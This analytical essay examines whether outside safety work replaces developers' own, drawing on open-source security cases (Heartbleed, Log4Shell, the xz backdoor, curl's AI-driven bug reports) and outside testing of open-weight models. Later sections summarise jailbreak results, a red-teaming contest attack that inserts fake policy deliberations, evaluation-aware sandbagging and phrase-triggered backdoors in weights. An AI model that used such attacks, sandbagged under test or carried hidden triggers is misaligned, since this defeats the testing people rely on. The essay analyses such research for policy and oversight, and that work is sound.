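Outsiders can most directly make a developer do more safety work by publishing embarrassing findings. A published flaw can drive away customers and attract regulators, so the developer loses more by neglecting safety. In the worked example, suppose one unit of outside work generates enough criticism to raise the developer's share of the harm from a fifth to three fifths. Its target rises from 1.4 units to 2.5. Outsiders supply one of those units, so the developer supplies 1.5, slightly more than before. If its share had risen only to two fifths, it would have supplied 1.1, less than before. With one unit of outside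 work, the developer does more than before only if criticism multiplies its share by more than 2.7.

That condition applies only when the outside work also protects people. A finding that exposes a flaw without fixing it gives the developer no protection to rely on, so the embarrassment can only increase its safety effort. Paul Röttger's test of Mistral 7B exposed flaws without fixing them, though criticism has little effect on a developer that openly intended to release an unrestricted model.

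### What substitution would look like

The best evidence of substitution comes from changes in outside help that are unrelated to the developer or its model. A government might open a testing institute, or a foundation might stop funding one. If the developer does less work on the same tasks after outside help grows, or more after it shrinks, it is probably substituting outside work for its own.

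Comparing popular models with obscure ones can make outside work seem to add to the developer's own when it actually replaces it. A popular model attracts more testers, but it can also do more harm, which raises the developer's target. Suppose *L*/*c* rises from 20 to 60 as a model becomes popular, while outside work rises from 1 to 1.5. The developer's effort then rises from 2.0 to 2.6, even though each unit of outside work still replaces one unit of the developer's.

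The tasks a developer cuts can also help show why it cut them. A developer that relies on outsiders can be expected to cut testing and guard models before data filtering, because outsiders can provide only the first two. One that is short of money would probably cut all three. One that thinks other people will remove its safeguards anyway has reason to spend less on safety training but can keep testing for dangerous capabilities.

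| Observation | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders start a large testing programme, and the developer cuts the same tests. | Substitution | A general budget cut at the same time |
| An outside programme closes, and the developer takes over its tests. | Earlier substitution | A new law or a recent scandal |
| The developer drops tests that outsiders do well and moves the staff to data filtering. | A division of labour, with no fall in total investment | A change in which dangers worry the developer most |
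| Outsiders report more flaws, and the developer hires people to repair them. | Outside work adds to the developer's | Growth of the whole company |
| Internal documents give community testing as the reason for dropping a task. | Substitution | A convenient excuse for a cut that managers wanted anyway |

Some evidence doesn't show whether outside work replaces a developer's own. If outside work doubles and a developer's spending does not change, the two may be independent, or the developer may already have cut its spending to zero. Grants to outside researchers are ambiguous too. In Varian's 1990 model, when two parties value a public good equally, even a tiny subsidy from one can lead the other to do all the work. A small grant programme may therefore save a developer from spending much more on its own safety work.

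## What does open-source software show about volunteer security work?

Companies that publish weights often support their case with the history of open-source software, which has depended on unpaid programmers for decades. That history also shows what companies do when they can leave security work to others.

The best-known version of the openness claim comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote in the late 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. eSecurity Planet's *With So Many Eyeballs, Is Open Source Security Better?* notes that some people have treated it as a doctrine explaining why open-source software should be more secure. In Raymond's longer version, if a program has enough testers and co-developers, they will quickly identify almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to one of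 them. The law therefore covers fixing bugs as well as finding them.

It also depends on the word "enough". The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) points out in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* that anyone can evaluate open code, but that doesn't mean anyone has.

### How long flaws survive

OpenBSD is an open-source operating system whose developers have long put security first. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) collected 140 vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) that people reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years. They searched older versions of the code to find when each flaw first appeared. Of the 140, 87 were already in the code when the study period began, and it took more than two and a half years for people to report the first half of those 87.

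The search made progress. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about two thirds of them by the end. Their result countered Rescorla's argument in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. If the rate never falls, finding and patching flaws hardly reduces the number left for attackers. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*. Both became more secure with age, although their newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

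Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking, and nobody records how much effort people put into searching. OpenBSD was also a favourable case, because Ozment and Schechter chose it for its developers' attention to security, and those developers had already audited it extensively before the study period. Less careful projects probably improve more slowly.

Slow progress was acceptable for OpenBSD because its code lasted. At least 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since the first, so a repair made in 1999 was still protecting users in 2005. Open-weight models don't last as long. Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, both released in 2025, have been public for less time than a typical old flaw survived in OpenBSD. A new model trained from scratch keeps none of the old weights, so testers have to check it for every flaw they found in the previous one.

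Code that many people work on can also be less secure. Meneely and Williams (2009) compared the change history of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with its known vulnerabilities. They found that files many developers had changed were more likely to be vulnerable. Meneely and Williams (2010) repeated the analysis with newer kernel data and two more projects, the PHP programming language and the network analyser Wireshark, and again found that developer activity was associated with vulnerabilities.

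The extra developers may not have caused the flaws. A complicated file needs more changes, attracts more developers and probably has more bugs whoever works on it. But the finding suggests that a long list of contributors is a poor measure of scrutiny, because most people edit a file to add or repair something, not to look for security flaws.

Open-source contributors also report spending little time on security. The Linux Foundation (2020), a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, worked with Harvard researchers to survey contributors. Respondents spent an average of 2.27% of their time on security, according to BetaNews' *Open source developers spend less than three percent of their time on security*. That is less than 14 minutes for someone who contributes ten hours a week. Respondents had little desire to do more. Dark Reading's *Open Source Developers Still Not Interested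 in Secure Coding* quotes the description of security as a "soul-withering chore".

Lack of pay alone doesn't explain this, because more than half of the respondents had employers who paid them specifically to develop open-source software. Pay improves security only if the employer wants security work done. AIwire's *Open Source Survey Reviews Project Security and Sustainability Issues* (2020) reports that only a little over 600 of the 1,866 people who responded finished the survey. The survey also left out security researchers who look for flaws without contributing code, though people like them found most of the flaws in the best-known cases.

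### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

Much of the web encrypts its traffic with OpenSSL, an open-source library that other programs build on. In April 2014 the project disclosed Heartbleed, a missing length check that let anyone read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. An outside contributor had written the faulty code, and a core OpenSSL developer had reviewed and accepted it. It had been public for more than two years.

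Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's money, wrote after Heartbleed that the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Some of the world's richest companies were using it. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, and a team at the Finnish testing company Codenomicon found the flaw independently at about the same time, in both cases as part of their jobs. In Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015), Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, reconciled such failures with Raymond's law by saying, "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking."

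Log4j is a library that Java programs use to record what they do. The Log4Shell flaw, which became public in December 2021, let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. In some games, typing the line into the chat was enough. A user had requested the feature responsible and supplied its code in 2013. A small group of volunteers maintained Log4j alongside their regular jobs. Chen Zhaojun, who worked on security at Alibaba Cloud, privately reported the flaw to them in November 2021.

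The volunteers published a fix in December and then several more, because the first was incomplete. Once somebody had looked at the code, the response was much closer to what Raymond predicted. But Log4j was built into thousands of other products, and each supplier had to update its own. An American government review board warned in 2022 that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or longer.

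In the xz case, an attacker exploited the volunteer system. Lasse Collin maintained xz, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. In 2022, when users complained about slow progress, he replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and that his health limited his work on it. Several accounts, which may well have belonged to the attacker, pressed him to share control. A contributor called Jia Tan had been sending useful patches since 2021, and Collin gradually trusted him with releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on a great many servers.

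Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor about five weeks later. He was measuring the performance of database software, not auditing xz, when he noticed that remote logins to his machine took half a second too long. He traced the delay to the backdoor, which by then had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

| Case | How long the flaw was public | Who maintained the code | Who found the flaw |
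|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Over two years | One full-time developer and some part-time helpers | Employees of Google and Codenomicon |
| Log4Shell | About eight years | Volunteers with other jobs | An employee of Alibaba |
| xz | About five weeks | One volunteer, and the attacker | An employee of Microsoft, by chance |

Outsiders with company salaries found all three flaws, while the maintainers had little or no money. These outsiders did not need the projects' permission to investigate, and Freund could trace the delay to xz only because he could take apart the program and its source code. The cases therefore support the claim that openness lets outsiders find flaws a project has missed, but they give much less support to the idea that unpaid people will do this work.

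Famous failures are a biased sample, because the public doesn't hear about it when a volunteer notices a mistake in a patch and asks for a correction. Closed software has also had disasters, and nothing here shows that OpenSSL would have been safer if its code had been secret.

### Companies start to pay

Within weeks of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, and the initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. In 2020 the foundation started a broader successor, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which works on standards and tools. Companies pledged more than $30 million after Log4Shell, according to OpenSSF's *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released*. Alpha-Omega, a programme that began in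 2022 with money from Microsoft and Google, supports security work at important projects.

AI companies have since joined them. In 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced that it, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would together give $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. The money is meant to help projects deal with a surge in vulnerability reports produced with AI.

These companies had used the software for years while paying little or nothing for its security, which looks like the free riding in Varian's model. But they learned from Heartbleed that volunteers were doing less than they had assumed and that a failure could cost them more. Either discovery would lead a company to spend more, so the payments don't prove that anyone had deliberately left the work to volunteers. It is more likely that few of them had asked who was doing the work, which in OpenSSL's case was one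 full-time developer.

Funding prompted by a disaster also tends to go to the project that had it. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, an open-source tool that moves data across the internet for other programs and runs on billions of phones, cars and televisions. In *The pressure*, he writes that he is jealous of projects that once shipped a horrible bug, because some of them then got money to hire several full-time engineers. He has worked on curl full-time since 2019, typically 50 hours a week, and companies that buy support contracts pay for some of that work.

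### When finding bugs became cheap

In April 2019 curl began paying people who reported vulnerabilities. This bug bounty led to 87 confirmed flaws and cost a little over $100,000, which an outside fund covered. That is a low price, less than $1,200 per flaw, but it does not include the time curl's maintainers spent on reports that turned out to be wrong. In earlier years more than 15% of reports identified a real vulnerability. In 2025 fewer than 5% did, because people hoping for a reward were sending in plausible reports of flaws that an AI model had made up.

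Curl tried several ways to stop AI-generated reports before it ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, the project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people opened new accounts, and public shaming helped, but not enough.

The junk reports then disappeared, but the work increased. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities. Almost all the reports involved AI. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and about two dozen other projects told him they were seeing the same trend. He mostly credits better tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. The maintainer of HAProxy, which distributes web traffic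 among servers, said in the same discussion that different people now report the same flaw several days in a row. He sees little point in keeping such flaws secret until a fix is ready, since anyone with the same tools, including attackers, can find them the next day.

AI tools have found flaws that people missed for many years. In June 2026 curl fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities in one release, most of which researchers had found with AI, as Security.NL reported in *Curl patcht recordaantal kwetsbaarheden, waaronder 25 jaar oud lek*. One had been in the code since March 2001, even though 1,465 people have contributed code to curl and several firms have audited it.

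However, none of the 18 was serious. Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company at first considered too good at finding vulnerabilities to release widely, scanned 178,000 lines of curl and reported five vulnerabilities. Curl's security team confirmed one, of low severity, according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The same model had found hundreds in Firefox, according to Security.NL's *AI-model Mythos ontdekt low severity kwetsbaarheid in Curl*. Stenberg thinks Mythos was mainly good marketing, but the list was also short because earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl. Long scrutiny can evidently leave a program with few dangerous flaws, at least when somebody works full-time on acting on the findings.

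That person is now the bottleneck. Stenberg's October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describe the reports as easy to generate, hard to process and seldom accompanied by a fix. Each takes hours or days to assess. Few people can help, because the security team works largely in private and needs advanced skills. In *Nödrop*, Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that several of his colleagues give up evenings and weekends for this work.

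In July 2026 curl's maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports. They promised to keep supporting paying customers, so a worried company had an obvious reason to become one, but Stenberg recalls in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that none did. He concludes that commercial users were not worried. They may have been right, since curl's recent flaws have been minor and a month is short. Still, this is one of the few times volunteers announced in advance that they would stop and everyone could see whether anyone took over, and nobody did.

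The reports kept coming, at about ten a day for part of October, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. The curl project then decided to handle all but the most serious ones in public, so that anyone could help assess them and check the fixes. Attackers will learn of minor flaws somewhat earlier, which Stenberg accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) because he sees no alternative. He expects the total work to stay the same and hopes that more people will share it. This applies Raymond's idea to repair, and it is too early to tell whether it works.

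The first big test came in November, when Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email through a free scanning service that curl had signed up for. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the results:

| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A real vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

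By this count, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. Some came with nearly perfect patches, but more often a person had to write the fix. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still open. An AI company can find bugs much faster than a small team can handle them. Stenberg is grateful for the reports but may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

Other companies have reached a similar conclusion. On 25 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, whose founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several banks and telecom firms. Varun Badhwar, who runs the security company Endor Labs, also a founding member, said at the launch that developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated open-source flaws found in recent months. He did not give a source for the figure.

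Akrites members contribute engineers and money to a shared team, which will work with maintainers to repair flaws before they become public. Where an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will do this work itself as "maintainer of last resort". InfoQ (2026) says that OpenSSF concentrates on standards and tools, whereas Akrites is supposed to get specific flaws fixed and the fixes installed. These are only commitments so far, but a group of large companies, some of which make the best bug-finding tools, has decided that the shortage is of paid people who can repair flaws.

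### From code to weights

The Linux Foundation argues in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that AI now needs the practices that made open-source software more secure, such as shared tools, transparent review and coordinated handling of vulnerabilities. The foundation also signed the July 2026 letter on open weights.

The argument is correct for one part of an AI system, the ordinary code that loads the weights, runs them and connects an agent to other programs. If that code is missing a length check, someone can find the flaw, fix it and send the fix to the project, as with OpenSSL.

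Some of the lessons about people also apply to open-weight models. Publishing a model doesn't guarantee that anyone tests it, and someone has to sort through what testers find. A developer who received thousands of prompts that make its model misbehave would have the same problem as curl's maintainers, because most of the prompts will be trivial and a few may matter a great deal.

The comparison with open-source software fails because people cannot read a model's weights the way they read code. A programmer who looks at the Heartbleed code can see that it copies as much memory as the sender asks for without checking how much the sender supplied. A large model consists of billions of numbers, none of which means anything on its own. Researchers can connect some patterns inside a model to things it does, but they cannot tell from reading the weights what it will do in an untested situation.

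Jia Tan hid most of the xz backdoor in compressed test files, because reviewers check code and tend to ignore data. Those files are the closest parallel in these cases to a model's weights, which are entirely data. If someone trained a model to behave badly whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input, a reviewer would have no suspicious line of code to find. Someone like Andres Freund, who discovered the xz backdoor, might still notice odd behaviour but could not trace it to its source in the same way.

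Fixing a model also differs from fixing software. The Heartbleed fix added a few lines that discard faulty requests, and the rest of OpenSSL worked as before. To stop a model from answering one kind of question, a developer has to train it further, which shifts many weights and can change its answers to harmless questions. The developer can then test whether the fault still appears but cannot tell where in the weights it was.

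Software projects can also combine the work of strangers. Curl's maintainers review each proposed change, merge the good ones and publish a single official version, which currently contains code by 573 people. No open-weight model has a comparable process. Someone who fine-tunes a safer Llama has made another variant, and Meta has no routine way of merging it into the original. Techniques exist for averaging the weights of two variants that each fix a different fault, but either fix might no longer work in the merged model, so someone would have to test it from the beginning.

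Akrites can take over an abandoned library because it has the same source code the original maintainer had. It could not do the same for an abandoned open-weight model whose developer had kept the training data and code private.

Open-weight AI also differs from these projects in who has the money. OpenSSL, Log4j and xz had maintainers with little money and rich users who could free ride on their work. Llama's maintainer, Meta, can afford to employ as many people as it needs to judge reports and retrain models. If Meta left that work to volunteers, they would not have the training data and code, or the authority to change the official model. Log4j's unpaid maintainers had the source code and controlled the official releases.

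## Who tests and studies open-weight models from outside?

Salaried engineers at other companies found Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor. Outside work on open-weight models seems to follow a similar pattern. Most of the well-known studies come from people paid by universities, governments, non-profits or security companies. Nobody has measured how much volunteers add.

### Who does the work and who pays

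| Who does the work | Who usually pays | What they mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | Governments, foundations and sometimes technology companies | Study how models work inside and build public tests |
| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the American CAISI | Taxpayers | Test for dangerous capabilities and develop safeguards |
| Non-profits, such as EleutherAI and FAR.AI | Mainly donors and foundations | Publish test software and study modified models |
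| Security companies, such as Cisco | Customers | Run automated attacks on many models |
| Contest entrants | The sponsor, but only if they win | Look for new flaws in one model |
| Individuals | Nobody | Test whatever interests them and post the results |

A single university study can have many funders. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced how about two million models on Hugging Face descend from one another. They thank about ten funders, including the MacArthur and Simons foundations, the US National Science Foundation, the US Air Force's research office and a fellowship named after LinkedIn.

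The author list of the survey of open-weight safety research by Casper and colleagues gives a rough idea of who works on the subject. Of the 22 authors, 11 list a university as their first affiliation, five a non-profit, four the UK AI Security Institute and two a company, and none is unaffiliated. But the list leaves out people who test models without writing papers, so it can't show that volunteers are rare.

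Volunteers can also become staff. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord and set up a non-profit institute in 2023.

The Linux Foundation asked open-source programmers how much time they spend on security and whether anyone pays them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of people who test AI models, so the number of volunteers and the share of known flaws they found are unknown.

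### What access to the weights adds

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sort tests by what the tester can access. With black-box access, testers can only send a model requests and read its answers, as customers of a closed service do. White-box access adds the weights, the ability to fine-tune them, and the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built the model, such as the training data, the code and the results of the developer's own tests. An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access but usually includes little of this outside-the-box information.

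One objection to relying on black-box tests is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests. They have to guess which ones matter, so a model can pass every test and still fail on an unusual request. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Testers who have a model's weights can search for failures with less guesswork. They can calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would change the output, and a program can follow the gradient towards a failure. Without the weights, the program has to change the request, read the new answer and try again.

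Researchers with the weights can also look at what happens inside a model. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) examined 23 open-weight models from four families, with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters (individual weights). For some models, the researchers had a base version, a version trained to follow instructions and a guard model, so they could track how each stage of training changed the internal patterns. Outsiders can study only the stages a developer chooses to publish, and the researchers had no base version of gpt-oss.

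Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally display. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) presents free software from FAR.AI that tests a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards. Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning, but they decide which training examples to accept, so a tester can't reproduce everything an attacker with the weights would do.

Open weights also let other people repeat a test. *TukaBench* (2026) measures how well eight closed models and six open-weight ones withstand harmful requests in African languages. During the study, the provider of two of the closed models, Grok-3 and Grok-4, withdrew them, so the researchers could report only the results they already had. Nobody outside the provider can check those results now, but anyone can still download the six open-weight models.

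However, TukaBench tested the open-weight models by sending requests to a hosting company, not by running them directly, so it had about the same view of the models as a closed service would have given. Many outside tests of open-weight models work this way, including Cisco's. These tests benefit because nobody can withdraw the model, but they would find the same flaws if the weights were secret and the service stayed online.

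*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, and that black-box tests show how a system would actually behave in use. The same test also works on models of any design. Talking to a chatbot tests the whole product, including filters and hidden instructions whose faults someone studying only the weights could miss. This position is compatible with the case for white-box tests. Black-box tests are good at showing how a product treats ordinary users, but white-box tests are better at showing what a determined attacker could do with a downloaded model.

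### OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. The same day, it offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The contest ran on Kaggle, a data science competition website. The smaller model needs 16 GB of memory and runs on most desktops and laptops, while gpt-oss-120b needs 80 GB. Using the smaller model let far more people take part, but they were searching for flaws in the less capable of the two.

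Teams of up to five people had 21 days to submit one entry to OpenAI's red-teaming challenge, and ten winning teams would receive $50,000 each, according to the news site Turkmenportal. The contest attracted more than 5,900 participants and over 600 teams, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Six hundred teams of five would include only 3,000 people, so a large share of the participants probably signed up but never entered anything.

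At most 50 people can have won money, less than 1% of the participants. The prize fund averages roughly $830 per team, for up to three weeks' work by as many as five people. So even a contest with large prizes gets most of its labour free or from people whose employers are paying them.

The successful entrants included a company, a research team and an individual. Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing AI systems, won one of the ten prizes and used the announcement to promote its platform. A team from MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, finished in the top 20 with a study of safeguards that depend on the model's reasoning. According to ndurner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, one individual received an honourable mention for work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model's performance drops when a request looks like a test. This behaviour makes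 results less reliable for everyone who tests models.

Another winning team, Charles Ye and Jasmine C., got past the model's rules about whose instructions take priority by adding fake deliberations about a made-up policy to the user's request, according to ndurner in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. The attack exploited a general flaw in how the model distinguished its own reasoning from a user's text.

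Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that participants in the challenge had to find vulnerabilities nobody had identified before. This rule discouraged duplicates, but it also meant nobody could win by checking whether well-known attacks still worked or how often. A contest like this produces a list of new flaws but little evidence of how safe the model is overall.

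The contest also began after anyone could download the weights. OpenAI had already run its own tests for hostile modification, so the contest did not replace all testing before release. It could still have replaced some ordinary red-teaming that OpenAI would otherwise have paid for, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

People who regularly win contests can earn some money, but not a salary. In a contest for attacking AI agents that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, the top ten participants won between about $2,600 and $9,300 each. The top five each found 924 ways to make an agent misbehave. The contest was not specifically about open-weight models, but it shows how much money skilled testers will work for.

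A contest at one DEF CON, an annual hacker conference, asked entrants to document major flaws in a language model, not just single requests that got past its safeguards. This description comes from a prize-winner's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### What outside tests have found

In November 2025 Cisco published *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), one of the broader tests of open-weight models by a security company. The researchers first sent each of eight models 1,024 single requests designed to get a harmful or forbidden answer, and an average of 13% succeeded. When they spread attacks over several messages, for example by starting with harmless questions and escalating, the average success rate rose to 64%.

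| Model | Release | Success with single requests | Success over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 22% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 17% | 87% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 6% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | March 2025 | 15% | 26% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 13% | 86% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.AI) | July 2025 | 7% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 6% | 40% |
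| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 18% | 80% |

Cisco shows convincingly that a test that sends one request at a time will badly underestimate how often a patient user gets through. The details deserve more caution. Cisco says that longer attacks were two to ten times as successful, but its own figures range from 1.7 to 8.5. It used another language model to judge the answers and warns that some judgements may be wrong. It also tested with its own product and recommends that companies buy such products.

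Cisco suggests that developers' priorities explain the differences. Meta and Mistral leave more of the safeguards to whoever builds a product on the model, and their models did badly in long conversations. Google's Gemma did best, but the model tested has only one billion parameters, far fewer than the others, and a very small model may fail to give a harmful answer because it isn't capable enough. Comparing eight models of such different sizes can't distinguish between the two explanations.

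*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) repeated the test on closed models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that attacks over several messages on 15 of these models succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, depending on the model. The worst closed model was nearly as easy to manipulate as Mistral Large 2, while the best was much harder to manipulate than any of the eight open-weight models.

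A larger comparison, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), tested 46 open-weight and 26 closed models as controllers for a robot that cares for patients. The median violation rate was 72.8% for the open-weight models and 23.7% for the closed ones. The middle half of the closed models all had lower violation rates than the median open-weight model. Model size and age may account for part of the gap, and one old closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reached 93.3%. This is outside work that a general-purpose developer would be unlikely to do, because few developers think about hospital robots.

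Individuals work on a smaller scale. In 2026 an independent researcher tested Mistral's recent models with harmful requests from a public benchmark. The newest ones refused 93–97% of them, clearly more than Mistral's models from late 2025, one of which refused 77%. When the researcher asked the models to answer in character, their average harm score rose to about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while comparable models from other developers mostly stayed near 0.04. To save money, the researcher used only 30 of the benchmark's 313 requests, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but such a large gap in harm scores is unlikely to be due to chance.

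Governments can afford larger evaluations. In September 2025 CAISI, an American government agency, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When its testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, researchers in other countries can run similar tests to check this result, which is useful because an American agency may welcome a finding that Chinese models are worse.

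### How many models get tested

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Of the roughly two million models on the site, 2,875 (less than 0.2%) accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

Downloads of language models are concentrated too. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main open-weight language models. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models had 476 million. In February 2026, Qwen had more than twice as many downloads as the next eight developers combined. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of people.

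Testers concentrate on the same model families. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares the safety of ten models, six of them open-weight: Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4, Qwen 3.5, Mistral Large 3 and Phi-4. *EvalSafetyGap*, Cisco's study, TukaBench and the comparison of 23 models' internal patterns together cover only nine families, and all four include Qwen and Llama.

Focusing on popular models is a sensible use of scarce effort, because a flaw in one affects more people. Many less popular models are fine-tuned copies of popular ones and may share their flaws. But fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so a good test result for the original doesn't guarantee one for the copy. Someone who wants to misuse a model can also choose one that nobody has tested.

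Nobody has counted how many open-weight models have had any outside safety evaluation. The hospital robot study covered 46, an unusually large number, which would be about 3% of Lambert and Brand's list. Other studies add more models, but they overlap heavily. In their survey, Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem, and say that even Hugging Face can struggle to find models that break its own rules.

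The open-source community also shifts from one developer's models to another's. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) reports that 44.0% of research papers that used a single family of language models used an open-weight one in 2026. Chinese models drove the recent growth, while the use of Llama and Mistral models declined from 2025 to 2026. Lambert and Brand find the same shift among people who modify models. European models, most of them Mistral's, made up 58% of new modified versions at their peak and 4% by February 2026. These figures cover all uses, not just safety work, but they suggest a risk for developers that plan around outside help, because the researchers who study their models this year may move to a competitor's next year.

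Outside test results often arrive months after a model's release. When Cisco published its test, five of the eight models had been public for at least six months, including Mistral Large 2, which had been public for 16. CAISI's evaluation appeared about four months after the release of one of the DeepSeek models it covered and about six weeks after another. The gpt-oss contest was faster because OpenAI organised it in advance, with entries due within three weeks of the models' release. Nobody publishes regular figures on these delays, and three cases are too few to show what is typical, but they suggest that outside testing happens sooner when a developer plans and pays for it.

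### Cost, missing data and the law

Outsiders can easily test small models. The median model that people downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had 406 million parameters, according to Longpre and colleagues, and an ordinary laptop can run it. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, which fill about 1,000 GB at one byte each. Holding them in memory takes 13 high-end chips with 80 GB each, and fine-tuning takes considerably more. A researcher can rent access from a hosting company instead, but then usually can't examine the activations or change the weights.

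The most capable models are the hardest for volunteers to study, and also the most likely to give someone real help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Lambert and Brand find that models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. A community that mostly uses small models may therefore do little to find the dangers of the largest ones.

Testing a model after hostile modification multiplies the cost, because testers need to try many modifications. Casper and colleagues write in their survey that a single fine-tuning attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. But an attacker can vary the training examples, the length of training and how strongly each example changes the weights, and a safeguard that survives one combination may fail against another.

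If a tester tries 250 combinations at $20 each, testing one model costs $5,000, and testing all 1,500 models on Lambert and Brand's list costs $7.5 million. The true figure would be higher, because $20 won't cover a run on the largest models. But $7.5 million is a small fraction of the cost of training one leading model, so the industry could afford a good deal of this testing. The bigger problem may be that no one is responsible for doing it.

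Without the training data, outsiders also cannot easily trace a flaw to its source or tell whether a test's questions were in that data. Outsiders have been getting more model weights but less of the data behind them. Longpre and colleagues report that models whose developers disclosed their training data and made it available fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

Outside researchers face less legal risk when they test open-weight models than closed ones. Closed providers often forbid bypassing their safeguards and can suspend the accounts of people who try. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a proposal for a "safe harbor", in which companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. It also cites a paper on whether ignoring a model's safety rules could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Someone who runs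 a downloaded model on their own computer has no account to lose and is not breaking into anyone else's machine.

Outside testers also face uncertainty about licences. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that weights don't fit neatly into copyright or European database law, so it is unclear how far a traditional licence applies to them. Some developers use licences that require ethical use, but no court has yet settled whether those terms are enforceable. A tester who deliberately makes a model produce harmful text might breach such a licence if a court read it literally.

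Meta's terms for Llama 4 go further and withhold the licence from people living in the European Union and companies based there, although people there may use products that contain the model. A university researcher in Paris testing Llama 4's weights therefore has a legal problem that a colleague in London does not. Researchers may well ignore this in practice, but a cautious university or company lawyer might take it seriously.

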